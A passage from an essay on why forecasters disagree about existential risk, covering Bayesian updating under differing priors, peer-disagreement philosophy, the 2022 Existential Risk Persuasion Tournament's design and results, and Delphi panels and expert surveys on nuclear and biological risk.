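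Hanson (2006) counters that if two people agree that each could just as easily have ended up with the other's prior, and that who got which had nothing to do with how likely the disputed event is, neither has grounds for favoring their own. Aaronson found that the length of the conversation was not the main obstacle to agreement, but he still argued against common priors. He writes that Sunday school lessons partly give five-year-olds their priors, rather than leading them to update a shared prior over possible religions. But he doesn't think every prior is rational, since almost any belief could then be justified by some prior.

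Cowen and Hanson agree with him about that, so the dispute is over how much priors can reasonably differ. No body of data settles what the prior for extinction by 2100 should be, and the reasonable range is probably wide. Still, if two informed people's estimates differ 250-fold, both should be uncomfortable with the gap.

Aumann noted that reconciling people's probabilities through a structured exchange, such as a Delphi panel, makes sense if the participants are implicitly exchanging information, but not if they have "innate" differences in priors.

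Differing priors can even stop people from learning each other's evidence. *Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2009) models people whose first estimates each combine a prior with private evidence. A listener who knows the speaker's prior can infer the evidence from the estimate, but one who doesn't can't tell whether a low estimate reflects reassuring evidence or a low prior. If the priors are also unrelated to one another, further rounds of exchanging estimates add nothing, and people in a large group end up about as far apart as their priors were. Forecasters who explain their priors along with their estimates avoid this loss of information, even if their differing priors still keep them apart.

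### The same evidence from different starting points

Suppose a concerned forecaster at 25% and a skeptic at 0.1% agree completely on how to read new evidence, and both give an alarming finding a likelihood ratio of 5. The concerned forecaster's odds rise from 1/3 to 5/3, a probability of 62.5%, and the skeptic's rise from 1/999 to 5/999, or about 0.5%. If the finding is reassuring instead, with a likelihood ratio of 1/5, their probabilities fall to about 6.3% and 0.02%.

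| | Concerned | Skeptic | Gap in points | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 0.10% | 24.9 | 250 | 5.81 |
| After the alarming finding | 62.5% | 0.50% | 62.0 | 126 | 5.81 |
| After the reassuring finding | 6.3% | 0.02% | 6.2 | 312 | 5.81 |

In both cases the two forecasters respond identically, and neither moves closer to the other's way of thinking. But the gap in percentage points more than doubles after the alarming finding and shrinks by three quarters after the reassuring one. The ratio between their probabilities falls in the first case and rises in the second, while the difference in log-odds stays the same in both.

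The 2022 tournament may contain an example of this. The experts' median for AI-caused extinction fell from 6% to 3%, as it would have if they had updated on shared evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.48. The same evidence would have taken the superforecasters' median from 0.5% to 0.24%, leaving a gap of about 2.8 percentage points, close to the actual 2.62. So reassuring news that both groups read in the same way could account for nearly all of the narrowing in percentage points, without either group persuading the other. But the superforecasters' median fell only to 0.38%, so the log-odds gap did shrink, by about 18%.

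### How much shared evidence it takes

More evidence eventually brings the two forecasters together, but alarming evidence first drives them further apart. After two independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 5 each, they are at 89% and 2.4%. After five such findings they are at 99.9% and 76%, a gap of 24 points, which is about as far apart as they began. A sixth narrows the gap to 6 points. Reassuring findings bring them together much faster. After two, each with a ratio of 1/5, the forecasters are only 1.3 points apart.

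The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. It requires that neither person gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. If both keep seeing the same evidence, each should be certain that their forecasts of future events will end up as close as one likes. In the informal version in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, Bayesians are certain that "joint inquiry will resolve disagreement". Log-odds are a poor guide to this kind of agreement, because our two forecasters remain 5.81 apart in log-odds even when both are practically sure of the answer.

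This theorem is of little help to people who forecast catastrophes, because it depends on evidence that keeps arriving, and nobody can observe a series of human extinctions. Six independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, combine to a ratio of more than 15,000, and it is hard to think of evidence that strong short of the catastrophe itself.

### When people disagree about what the evidence means

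Merging also depends on people knowing how the evidence relates to the truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, identify conditions under which even a vanishingly small doubt about this leaves substantial disagreement after infinitely many observations.

In an extreme case, the same evidence can push two forecasters further apart. Suppose 60% of safety tests on AI systems find something alarming, year after year. One forecaster thinks this is the rate to expect if the systems are dangerous. The other thinks testers look so hard for trouble that safe systems would produce the same rate, and dangerous ones a much higher rate. As more tests confirm the 60% rate, the first forecaster becomes more confident that the systems are dangerous, and the second that they are safe. If the concerned forecaster gives a finding a likelihood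 ratio of 5 and the skeptic gives it 1/5, their probabilities of catastrophe move from 25% and 0.1% to 62.5% and 0.02%, and the log-odds gap grows from 5.81 to 9.03.

Two people with opposing beliefs sometimes both become more confident after seeing the same data. Psychologists call this belief polarization, and many have taken it as a sign of irrationality. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) use Bayesian networks, which map how hypotheses and data depend on one another, to find cases in which ideal reasoners would also polarize. Differences in background beliefs can cause this. If officers catch a false alarm in a nuclear early-warning system, someone who thinks the safeguards are sound may count this as a success and lower their estimate of the probability of accidental war, while someone who thinks luck has prevented war so far may count it as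 another narrow escape and raise theirs. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, the same researchers found polarization to be fairly common in the models they simulated, but their simulations didn't measure how common it is among people.

Kevin Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that the Bayesian rule about expected revisions still applies when priors differ. A skeptic who goes into a debate expecting, on average, to come out more skeptical breaks it. Dorst rejects the rule because people can often predict which way their opinions will drift. Organizers who accept the rule could check whether participants follow it by asking them before a debate what they expect to believe afterward.

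### Advice for a forecaster who meets an equal

Philosophers have asked what a person should do on learning that an equally able and informed peer disagrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who remembers the family piano being in the living room, while their sister remembers it in the den. The sister lived in the same house and is just as intelligent, honest and good at remembering.

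Adam Elga and David Christensen defend the equal-weight view, according to which disagreement alone doesn't give someone a reason to think themselves more reliable than a peer if they had none before. In Christensen's best-known case, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic calculate each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and take the friend's answer as seriously as their own.

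Thomas Kelly objects that this neglects the evidence they started with. If one person reasoned well from it and the other badly, the disagreement doesn't put them in the same position. The peer's opinion is further evidence to weigh alongside the original, and whoever read the original evidence correctly may be entitled to revise their view less.

Under the equal-weight view, a skeptic at 0.1% and an equally able opponent at 25% should both revise their probabilities substantially. How far each should move depends on how they average, since the midpoint is about 12.6% in probability but about 1.8% in log-odds. Two people who fully accept the view could therefore still differ sevenfold if they averaged differently. Neither camp in the 2023 study moved close to either figure.

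Kelly would have both of them reassess the arguments, counting the other's opinion as one consideration among several. If the arguments support something like 0.1%, the skeptic can stay fairly close to that figure and the concerned forecaster should move more. This seems right as an account of who is justified, but it is hard to use as advice because each will think they are the one who read the evidence correctly.

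Elga himself makes an exception for messy disputes in which people disagree about many connected questions. Each person then has reason not to regard the other as an equal on the subject. Concerned forecasters and skeptics often disagree about how fast AI will improve and how well societies will respond, so the exception may cover many of them. The exception is convenient because it lets people discount whoever disagrees with them most. A forecaster would find it harder to invoke against an opponent with a better record on short-range questions.

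## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the largest of its kind, began in June 2022 and ran for four months. Its 169 participants debated how likely humanity is to survive the century. About half were superforecasters and the rest were domain experts, so each group had good reason to take the other seriously.

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said the idea for the tournament came from the pandemic. After COVID-19 arrived, he and Tetlock noticed people claiming to have seen it coming. The two couldn't find a systematic survey of what a large group of informed people thought about catastrophic risks, so in the summer of 2021 they applied for a grant to run one. They also wanted to learn how to reward good debate about questions that nobody can score for decades.

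### Who took part

The institute gives conflicting figures for the size of the two groups. Its index page for posts on the project, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The 2023 working paper gives 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters.

The index page evidently swapped the sizes of the two groups. According to a footnote in the 2025 journal article, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished the tournament. The footnote appears in *Deep Analysis*, a comparison of the paper's two versions that the AI model Claude wrote for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research. If 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started, 19% and 51% dropped out, the same rates that a reader of the working paper mentioned under the institute's announcement. With the sizes reversed, the rates would be 10% and 56%.

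The 80 experts included 32 on AI, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk, 9 on climate and 15 generalists who study long-run threats to humanity. The "domain expert" median for each risk comes only from specialists in that risk, so the nuclear figure depends on about a dozen people.

The organizers approached existential-risk organizations, university departments and research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. More than 500 people expressed interest. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. The organizers recruited the superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a commercial forecasting company.

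### From solo forecasts to mixed teams

Participants first worked alone, without seeing anyone else's answers. Everyone estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much money developers would spend on the largest AI training run. They could answer more, and a few answered all 45. Participants had to explain their numbers in writing.

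The organizers then teamed superforecasters with other superforecasters and experts with experts from every field, so an AI researcher might discuss nuclear winter with a biologist. Teammates read one another's forecasts and reasons, argued, and revised their estimates.

The two sides first met after that, when the organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, as Matt Clancy describes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Members debated again before submitting new individual forecasts. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. By the end, participants had written more than five million words, about a million of them on AI.

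Participants could earn money for accuracy on short-run questions, for predicting others' forecasts and for persuasive explanations. The organizers wanted explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, but nobody can check that for a question about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute instead tried bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted others' forecasts well.

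These payments gave people a reason to understand and persuade the other side, but no direct reason to change their own minds about 2100. A superforecaster who correctly predicted that AI experts would say 3% could collect the reward for that prediction and still believe 0.38%.

### Where the forecasts ended up

The organizers stopped collecting forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final median forecasts for 2100 are below. Catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that the population falls below 5,000.

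| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in points | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 | 0.93 |
| Catastrophe, AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.87 | 5.6 | 1.84 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6.0 | 1.84 |
| Extinction, AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.62 | 7.9 | 2.09 |
| Extinction, nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.48 | 7.4 | 2.01 |

The institute reported that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and most similar on nuclear war. For extinction, this contrast depends heavily on the measure. The AI gap is more than five times the nuclear gap in percentage points, but the two gaps are nearly equal in log-odds. The nuclear forecasts look close mainly because both probabilities are small. A nuclear expert and a superforecaster would have needed almost as much evidence to reach each other's position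 as an AI expert and a superforecaster would.

The superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance of a biological catastrophe by 2100, with 0.8% for engineered pathogens alone. They put extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. Toby Ord ranked the two risks in the opposite order, estimating that engineered pandemics were about thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Ord used a different definition and deadline from the tournament's, but those differences can hardly explain such a large reversal.

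Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Before the tournament, Karger had thought that experts might be worse at handling small probabilities and so give higher numbers for every risk. This result counts against that idea, since the two groups agreed on a probability far smaller than the ones they disagreed about.

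Dividing each group's median probability of AI extinction by its median for AI catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction: 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. This is only an approximation, because a ratio of medians isn't the median of individual forecasters' ratios. It suggests that the eightfold gap on extinction comes mostly from disagreement about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity in the first place. In the 2023 study of AI risk, considerably more of the disagreement was about what would happen after most people had died.

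Clancy used the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe to assess whether faster science is worth its dangers, treating them as "the gold standard" but warning that they might be wrong and that the two groups disagreed substantially.

### How far people moved

In their 2025 article, Karger and colleagues concluded that "neither side materially moved the other's views" in four months of discussion. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, a drop of 0.72 in log-odds, which brought them closer to the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, a drop of 0.28, which took them further from the experts. All of the narrowing therefore came from the experts, and the superforecasters' move cancelled nearly two fifths of it.

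Karger and his colleagues also had research assistants read the text to identify what participants had argued about. On AI, participants kept returning to how fast the technology would progress, whether developers could align it (make it pursue what people actually want), and whether people would deploy dangerous systems. The less worried participants expected regulation or limits on data to slow progress, and they trusted people not to use clearly risky systems. The more worried participants expected people to rely increasingly on AI as it improved. Karger cautioned that this account depended on the researchers' own interpretation of a huge amount of text.

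The institute reported that few minds changed "even among the most active participants". This is evidence against the idea that the two sides stayed apart because they barely talked, since more discussion should then have moved the most active people most. But participants chose how active to be. Someone who writes long posts about AI risk may do so because their opinion is already firm, and the same posts might have had more effect on a quieter reader with less fixed views.

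Too few participants gave both an initial and a final forecast on the shorter-run questions, which could otherwise have been very informative. Karger called this a flaw of the project. With 45 questions across so many fields, participants answered more of them as time went on, so the organizers could report only final forecasts.

This gap matters because the persuasion score that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed earlier that year requires a reader's forecasts before and after reading an argument, as well as the question's outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute has since recorded outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. With enough paired forecasts on those 38, it could have checked whether people who moved toward an opponent's view became more accurate.

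### The experts who left

About half of the experts left before the end, which makes any change in their median hard to interpret. If 51 of 100 experts leave and nobody changes their mind, the median of the remaining 49 can fall anywhere from the 25th to the 76th of the original estimates, ranked from lowest to highest. It is the 25th if the 51 most worried experts leave, and the 76th if the 51 least worried leave. If only 19 in 100 leave, as among the superforecasters, the new median must lie between the 41st and 60th estimates.

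Real dropouts wouldn't be sorted so neatly. But the group whose median moved more also lost more people, so at least part of the experts' fall from 6% to 3% may have come from worried experts leaving. According to *Deep Analysis*, the working paper discussed the 34% overall dropout rate at some length, and the journal version reduced this to a footnote stating that relevant analyses include people who left. The Unjournal's evaluators had asked whether the researchers had adequately considered bias from attrition, and neither version formally analyzes it.

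The dropout also suggests that the experts who joined may not have been typical. A commenter under the institute's announcement argued that spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but odd for a specialist with a job. The specialists who signed up may therefore have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world. The commenter suggested recruiting another group of equally busy academics who don't work on existential risk, and seeing whether those who agreed to take part also gave high estimates. This seems a good test. If they did, some of the gap between experts and superforecasters would reflect who volunteers rather than expertise.

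### Five million words, but how much conversation?

The 169 participants wrote five million words over four months, or about 30,000 words each. This total includes the rationales people wrote for their own forecasts, whether or not anyone answered them, so it overstates how much they debated each other.

Several participants later described the exchange as slow and tiring. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single pandemic question. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten the details and had to rely on notes. Other people's notes seemed hastily written and took effort to read. The participant never felt any connection with the team, a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Teams of three to five, with experts focusing on the questions they knew about, might have worked better.

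Damien Laird, who also took part, doubted whether comment threads could change people's minds. He had often learned from conversations and changed his mind in them, but couldn't recall this ever happening in a thread where people reply hours or days later. He kept wanting to set up a chat server and arrange calls so that people could examine each other's assumptions. He accepted that this would have been hard to organize, and that calls would have made the exchange much harder to analyze.

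Another participant pointed out that superforecasters and experts met only after months of work, when people were running out of energy, and that the organizers had dropped the minimum forum activity they required in the earlier team stage. As a result, the stage that mattered most for persuasion between the two groups got the least effort. The same participant later added that other factors hindered persuasion more, including biases on both sides and team loyalty that made people stubborn.

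Karger and colleagues have accepted part of this criticism. In passages of the 2025 article that *Deep Analysis* quotes, they compare their design with a Delphi panel and note that participants weren't necessarily anonymous after the solo stage. They think this "may have been a mistake", because people find it easier to retreat from a position they haven't defended in public. They suggest keeping all judgments anonymous throughout a future tournament. That may help less than they hope, because at least one team already consisted largely of anonymous usernames, and someone who has argued for 0.1% under the same username since July also has a position to defend.

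The Unjournal's evaluators raised the related worry that showing participants the "Prior Forecasts" might have anchored them, so that they adjusted too little from those numbers. The organizers could have tested this easily by hiding the earlier numbers from half the participants.

All these accounts come from the few people who cared enough to comment afterward, and shallow discussion can't fully explain why the two sides stayed apart. In the 2023 study, people debated a single topic for eight weeks, many of them on calls, and the gap closed by only 8% in log-odds. Better discussion might have moved people further in 2022, but the later result gives little reason to expect that it would have brought them together.

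### Whether the experts were the right people

AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) listed the tournament before its results came out and expressed concern about the quality of its sample. Zach Stein-Perlman was invited to take part as an AI expert, although he was not one. Another person, who had found the tournament through a blog, wrote that they were selected and took part for a while despite having no relevant qualifications. By one count, eight of 14 biological-risk experts were graduate students.

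Two anecdotes are weak evidence about 80 people, who also included well-published AI researchers from leading labs. A larger problem is that someone can know a great deal about AI and very little about the arguments that it might kill everyone. In a survey of the participants, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. So the experts as a group were much more familiar with the subject, but more than half of them had averaged less than four hours a week on it. If many of them couldn't present the strongest case for alarm, we can learn less about that case from the superforecasters' refusal to change their forecasts.

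Critics have also pointed to recruitment from effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can and takes extinction risks unusually seriously. About 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute acknowledges in its report that those who signed up can't be taken as representative of experts in their fields. If the movement attracts people who worry about AI, the experts' 3% estimate may be higher than AI researchers in general would have given.

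This explanation doesn't fit the nuclear war estimates well. People in the movement usually consider nuclear war a smaller threat to human survival than other risks. Ord, for example, puts the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1%. The tournament's nuclear experts gave 0.55% for extinction alone, a narrower outcome that should be less likely. Membership of the movement may have raised the AI estimates, but it doesn't explain in general why the experts were more worried than the superforecasters.

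A biased sample can still suit a test of persuasion. Organizers who want to know whether opponents can change each other's minds need real opponents, and they would learn little from experts who already agreed with the superforecasters. The bias matters when someone treats the medians as the opinion of a profession, or the experts' failure to change their forecasts as typical of scientists. People who have organized part of their lives around a danger probably have more to lose by changing their minds about it.

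### The missing statistical tests

The Unjournal published *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) on July 29, 2024, and *Evaluation 2* three days later. According to *Deep Analysis*, their summary criticized the working paper for confidence intervals that didn't capture the uncertainty properly, and for not estimating how far forecasts depended on one another or performing statistical inference. It also questioned the methods for combining forecasts. The researchers had sent no written response, and the journal article kept the same approach.

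That approach reports a median with a bootstrapped confidence interval. The analyst randomly resamples the forecasters thousands of times, allowing repeats, and takes the median of each sample to see how much it varies. The resulting intervals can be surprisingly narrow. In a discussion under the institute's announcement, one reader noted that for extinction from any cause, the upper end of the superforecasters' interval was only about twice the lower end. Another replied that these intervals describe what the median person would say and leave out how unsure each person is. Rounding narrows them further, because if a large share of people answer exactly 1%, nearly every new sample has a median of 1%.

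Dependence between the forecasts, which Karger himself has warned about, is a more serious problem. A standard formula gives the number of independent people that a sample is worth:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of people, m is the size of each team, and ρ is the correlation between teammates' answers. With 111 finishers in teams of twelve and a modest correlation of 0.2, the sample is worth about 35 independent people. The formula applies to averages and only roughly to medians, and nobody has published the true correlation. Still, intervals that ignore it are likely to be too narrow.

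Formal tests of movement might not have helped much either, because the relevant groups were so small. If AI experts left at the same rate as the other experts, about 16 of the 32 finished. The simplest test compares the number of people who moved in each direction with what chance would produce. Even if all 16 changed their estimates, at least 13 would have to move the same way for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. About six nuclear experts would remain, and all six would have to move the same way. So a test could easily miss a real shift in one of these medians.

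The criticism of how the researchers combined forecasts seems weaker, since medians cope better than averages with extreme answers and zeros.

### No group that didn't argue

Everyone who stayed in the tournament went through the same sequence of solo forecasts, team discussion and mixed teams. No comparable group kept forecasting alone until October, so researchers can't separate the effects of discussion from those of news and dropout. The institute's separate survey of the public can't serve as a control group, since its respondents were neither experts nor superforecasters and didn't follow the same schedule.

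The gap on AI extinction shrank by about 0.45 in log-odds. If news and dropout alone would have narrowed it by that much, the exchange had no effect on it, but if they would have widened it by that much, the exchange narrowed it by about 0.9. The tournament's data are compatible with both possibilities, and also with the exchange widening the gap while news and dropout narrowed it. The design therefore cannot establish that neither side persuaded the other, although the superforecasters drifted away from the experts, which makes it plausible that the superforecasters, at least, were not persuaded.

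Even without a comparison group, the tournament supports a weaker conclusion, that four months of written argument, with money for persuading people, were not enough to produce agreement. The AI experts' final probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Whatever effect news or dropout had, both groups gave these answers after seeing each other's numbers and reasons.

The organizers could have learned more from the same people by choosing half the teams at random and keeping superforecasters and experts apart in those teams until the end. Both halves would have followed the same news and grown equally tired of the forum, so any extra narrowing in the mixed teams would have come from meeting the other side. But with about a dozen people to a team, 169 participants make only fourteen teams, so this experiment could have detected only a large effect.

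## Delphi panels and expert studies on nuclear and biological risk

The two sides in the XPT were still far apart after four months, but members of Delphi panels usually end up much closer together. In the first such panel, researchers at the RAND Corporation asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further rounds of anonymous questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to 360, so the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most cases a wide spread in the first round narrows in every later round.

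Panelists can shift toward the group's answer once they see it, without learning anything about the question. So even this much narrowing on human extinction would not by itself show that a panel had made real progress.

### What averaging alone can do

The statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of this process in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of everybody's latest estimates, including their own:

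x_i(t + 1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_j(t) is person j's estimate in round t, and w_ij is the weight that person i gives it. Each person's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round. If everyone gives some weight to everyone else, the group ends in complete agreement, however far apart its members began.

Real panels seldom go that far. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen accounted for lasting disagreement by letting people keep some weight on their first estimate, x_i(1):

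x_i(t + 1) = (1 − s) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + s x_i(1)

The number s measures how firmly a person holds to their initial view, and it can differ between people. At s = 0 the model is the same as DeGroot's, and at s = 1 the person never changes their view.

Suppose three panelists put the chance of a nuclear war at 1%, 4% and 25%, which average 10%. After each round, the organizer announces the average, and each panelist moves their latest estimate halfway toward it. In the Friedkin–Johnsen version, they do the same but give their first estimate a fifth of the weight.

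| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 1%, 4%, 25% | 5.5%, 7%, 17.5% | 7.8%, 8.5%, 13.8% | 10%, 10%, 10% |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, s = 0.2 | 1%, 4%, 25% | 4.6%, 6.4%, 19% | 6.0%, 7.4%, 16.6% | 7%, 8%, 15% |

Even the more stubborn panel loses two thirds of its spread, which falls from 24 points to 8.

The figure a panel settles on can depend on which summary the organizer sends out. DeGroot's panelists would all have ended at 4% if the organizer had announced the median, as Delphi organizers typically do, or at about 4.9% if the panelists had averaged in log-odds. Nobody has given a reason for any of these figures, and the final figure contains no information that wasn't already in the first three answers.

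The model can also produce two lasting clusters if the members of each camp give weight only to others in their own camp. Some Delphi panels have split into two schools of thought like this.

Opponents on AI risk seem to give each other's forecasts very little weight. If the skeptics in the 2023 study moved from 0.10% to 0.12% purely by averaging their own figure with the concerned group's 25%, they gave that 25% a weight of about 0.08%. By the same method, the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% implies a weight of 20% on the skeptics' figure. If both groups averaged in log-odds instead, the weights were about 3% for the skeptics and 5% for the concerned group. These calculations are rough because they treat each group's median as one person's forecast, but the skeptics look very different from panelists who move halfway on either scale.

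### Numbers and reasons

Moving toward the group's estimates can be sensible, since they are evidence about what the other panelists know. But a number alone doesn't show what it was based on. If five panelists all took their estimates from the same article, a sixth who sees five similar numbers may count the article five times. If the panelists also gave written reasons, the sixth could notice the shared source.

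The way panelists revise their estimates should show whether they are responding to the group's median or to each other's reasons. Those who respond only to the median move toward it, and those furthest from it have the most room to move. Those who respond to reasons can move in any direction, so if an outlier makes a good argument, others should move toward the outlier and the median should shift.

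In a 1996 Delphi experiment, Gene Rowe and George Wright showed some forecasters the group's figures, showed others the reasons people had given, and asked others simply to answer again. The forecasters who read reasons changed their answers least, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. This suggests that a panel's answers can converge more for poor reasons than for good ones.

Their 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, is more favorable to the method as a whole. In the studies that compared Delphi panels with a plain average of individual answers, Delphi was more accurate in twelve, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was better in five comparisons, worse in one and about equal in two. Many of these experiments used students and questions whose answers could be found in an almanac. That is a reasonable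 test of whether the procedure works at all, but people guessing about 2100 can't correct one another the way people who have half-forgotten a fact can.

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) isolated the effect of seeing other people's estimates without their reasons. They recruited 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of twelve, and paid them for accurate answers to six questions about Swiss geography and crime. Each student answered every question five times. Between answers, depending on the question, the student saw nothing, the group's average or everyone's individual estimates. When students saw others' estimates, the spread shrank, but the group's collective error did not improve. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, or outside it, while the students grew more confident. An organizer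 would have been wrong to read the narrower range as a sign of knowledge, as the students apparently did.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found a more encouraging result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They put 1,360 people into online groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar. Participants gave a first estimate and revised it twice. In one set of groups, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw their average answer. In another, one person at the center was connected to everyone else, and in a control set nobody saw other people's answers. In the groups with equal numbers of contacts, the average estimate became more accurate as individual estimates converged. People who started closer to the truth revised less, so the others moved toward them. In the centralized groups, the result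 depended on whether the central person's estimate pulled the group toward the truth.

For example, if the true probability is 4% and the panelist who gave that estimate refuses to move, the panelists at 1% and 25% gradually move to 4%. If the panelist at 25% refuses to move instead, everyone ends at 25%. Averaging therefore helps only if the people who hold out are the accurate ones. People who are good at the candy task may well sense that they are. It is far from clear that the same is true of extinction, where no forecaster has ever had feedback. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction moved less than the experts', which could reflect either confidence based on skill or obstinacy.

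### A panel that forecast war twice

RAND also used Delphi to forecast war. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), a panel on preventing war estimated the chance of another major war within 10 years and within 25 years, first in June 1963 and again in January 1964. The 10-year median was 10% both times. The report's summary gives a 25-year median of 25%, but a later passage gives 20%.

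Gordon and Helmer drew the quartiles as bars on a chart without printing the values, so nobody can calculate exactly how far the spread narrowed. They describe a pronounced downward shift in the 10-year estimates, although the median did not change. Among the members who answered both times, none raised their 10-year estimate, and the median member cut it by a fifth, which would turn an estimate of 10% into 8%.

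A shared response to the news fits this result better than movement toward the middle, which should have raised the lowest estimates. Gordon and Helmer suspected that events had made most members more optimistic. Between the two questionnaires, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests.

Four of the study's other panels, on science, automation, space and weapons, forecast when various developments would happen. On questions the organizers asked more than once, the range of the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five eighths of its original width. Persuasion was only part of the reason, because panel membership changed, about two months passed between rounds, and the organizers dropped some questions on which the first answers diverged widely.

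The organizers also reworded questions that panelists had understood differently. At first, a quarter of the automation panel thought machines would never reach a certain level of intelligence. After the organizers redefined the question as a machine that scores above 150 on an IQ test, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. After they explained what it meant for a machine to comprehend the test, that range narrowed to 1984 to 2000. The panelists may have held much the same views all along but interpreted the question differently.

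The procedure also put more pressure on people outside the consensus. The organizers announced the majority view and asked those who disagreed strongly to explain themselves, so the easiest way to avoid writing an explanation was to move toward the majority. Gordon and Helmer described the feedback as a "milder form of anonymous social pressure" than a face-to-face meeting. They accepted that they should have pressed dissenters harder for reasons and given the others a chance to criticize those reasons. Without that step, a panel can't tell whether dissenters moved because they heard better arguments or because they were outnumbered.

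The war panel also shows that a group's median can badly misrepresent its members. Members estimated how far the risk would fall if governments vigorously pursued the measures each member favored. The group's median estimate of the risk over the next ten years fell by 75%, but the median reduction among individual members was only 25%.

### Surveys that asked only once

Most later studies of nuclear risk can't test convergence, because they collected one estimate from each person without having participants exchange views. The best-known is *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), for which US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists and received 85 replies. The respondents' median probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years was 20%, and the mean was 29.2%. One respondent answered 0% and four answered 100%. For a major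 biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths, the median was also 20% and the mean was 32.6%. Lugar did not show the respondents one another's answers and ask them to reconsider.

Neither kind of attack happened in those ten years. That single outcome is weak evidence about whether a 20% forecast was accurate, but it shows that the four people who were certain of an attack were wrong.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far. In it, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The experts' median was 5%, with the middle half of their answers between 1% and 18.5%. The superforecasters' median was 1%, with the middle half between 0.15% and 2.3%. A separate sample of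 401 members of the public had a median of 10%.

The experts and superforecasters spent a median of nine hours on two surveys and wrote more than 747,000 words of explanation in total. But they wrote for the researchers, not for each other, and the second survey, which was about policies, gave them no chance to respond to opponents. The study therefore measures their disagreement very well but doesn't show whether argument could reduce it.

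The study gives a hint of what a Delphi round might have done. Participants also predicted the experts' median answer. The third of experts who predicted it least accurately had a median forecast of 25% for a nuclear catastrophe, compared with 2% for the most accurate third. Many of the most worried experts evidently had a poor idea of what their colleagues thought, which a summary of the results would have corrected. If every expert had then moved halfway to the group's median of 5%, the range of the middle half of answers would have narrowed from 1%–18.5% to 3%–12%, approximately. The organizers could have reported a striking move toward consensus even though nobody had heard a new argument about nuclear war.

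The Forecasting Research Institute has also collected estimates of how large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, affect biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The experts' median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that the models had reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

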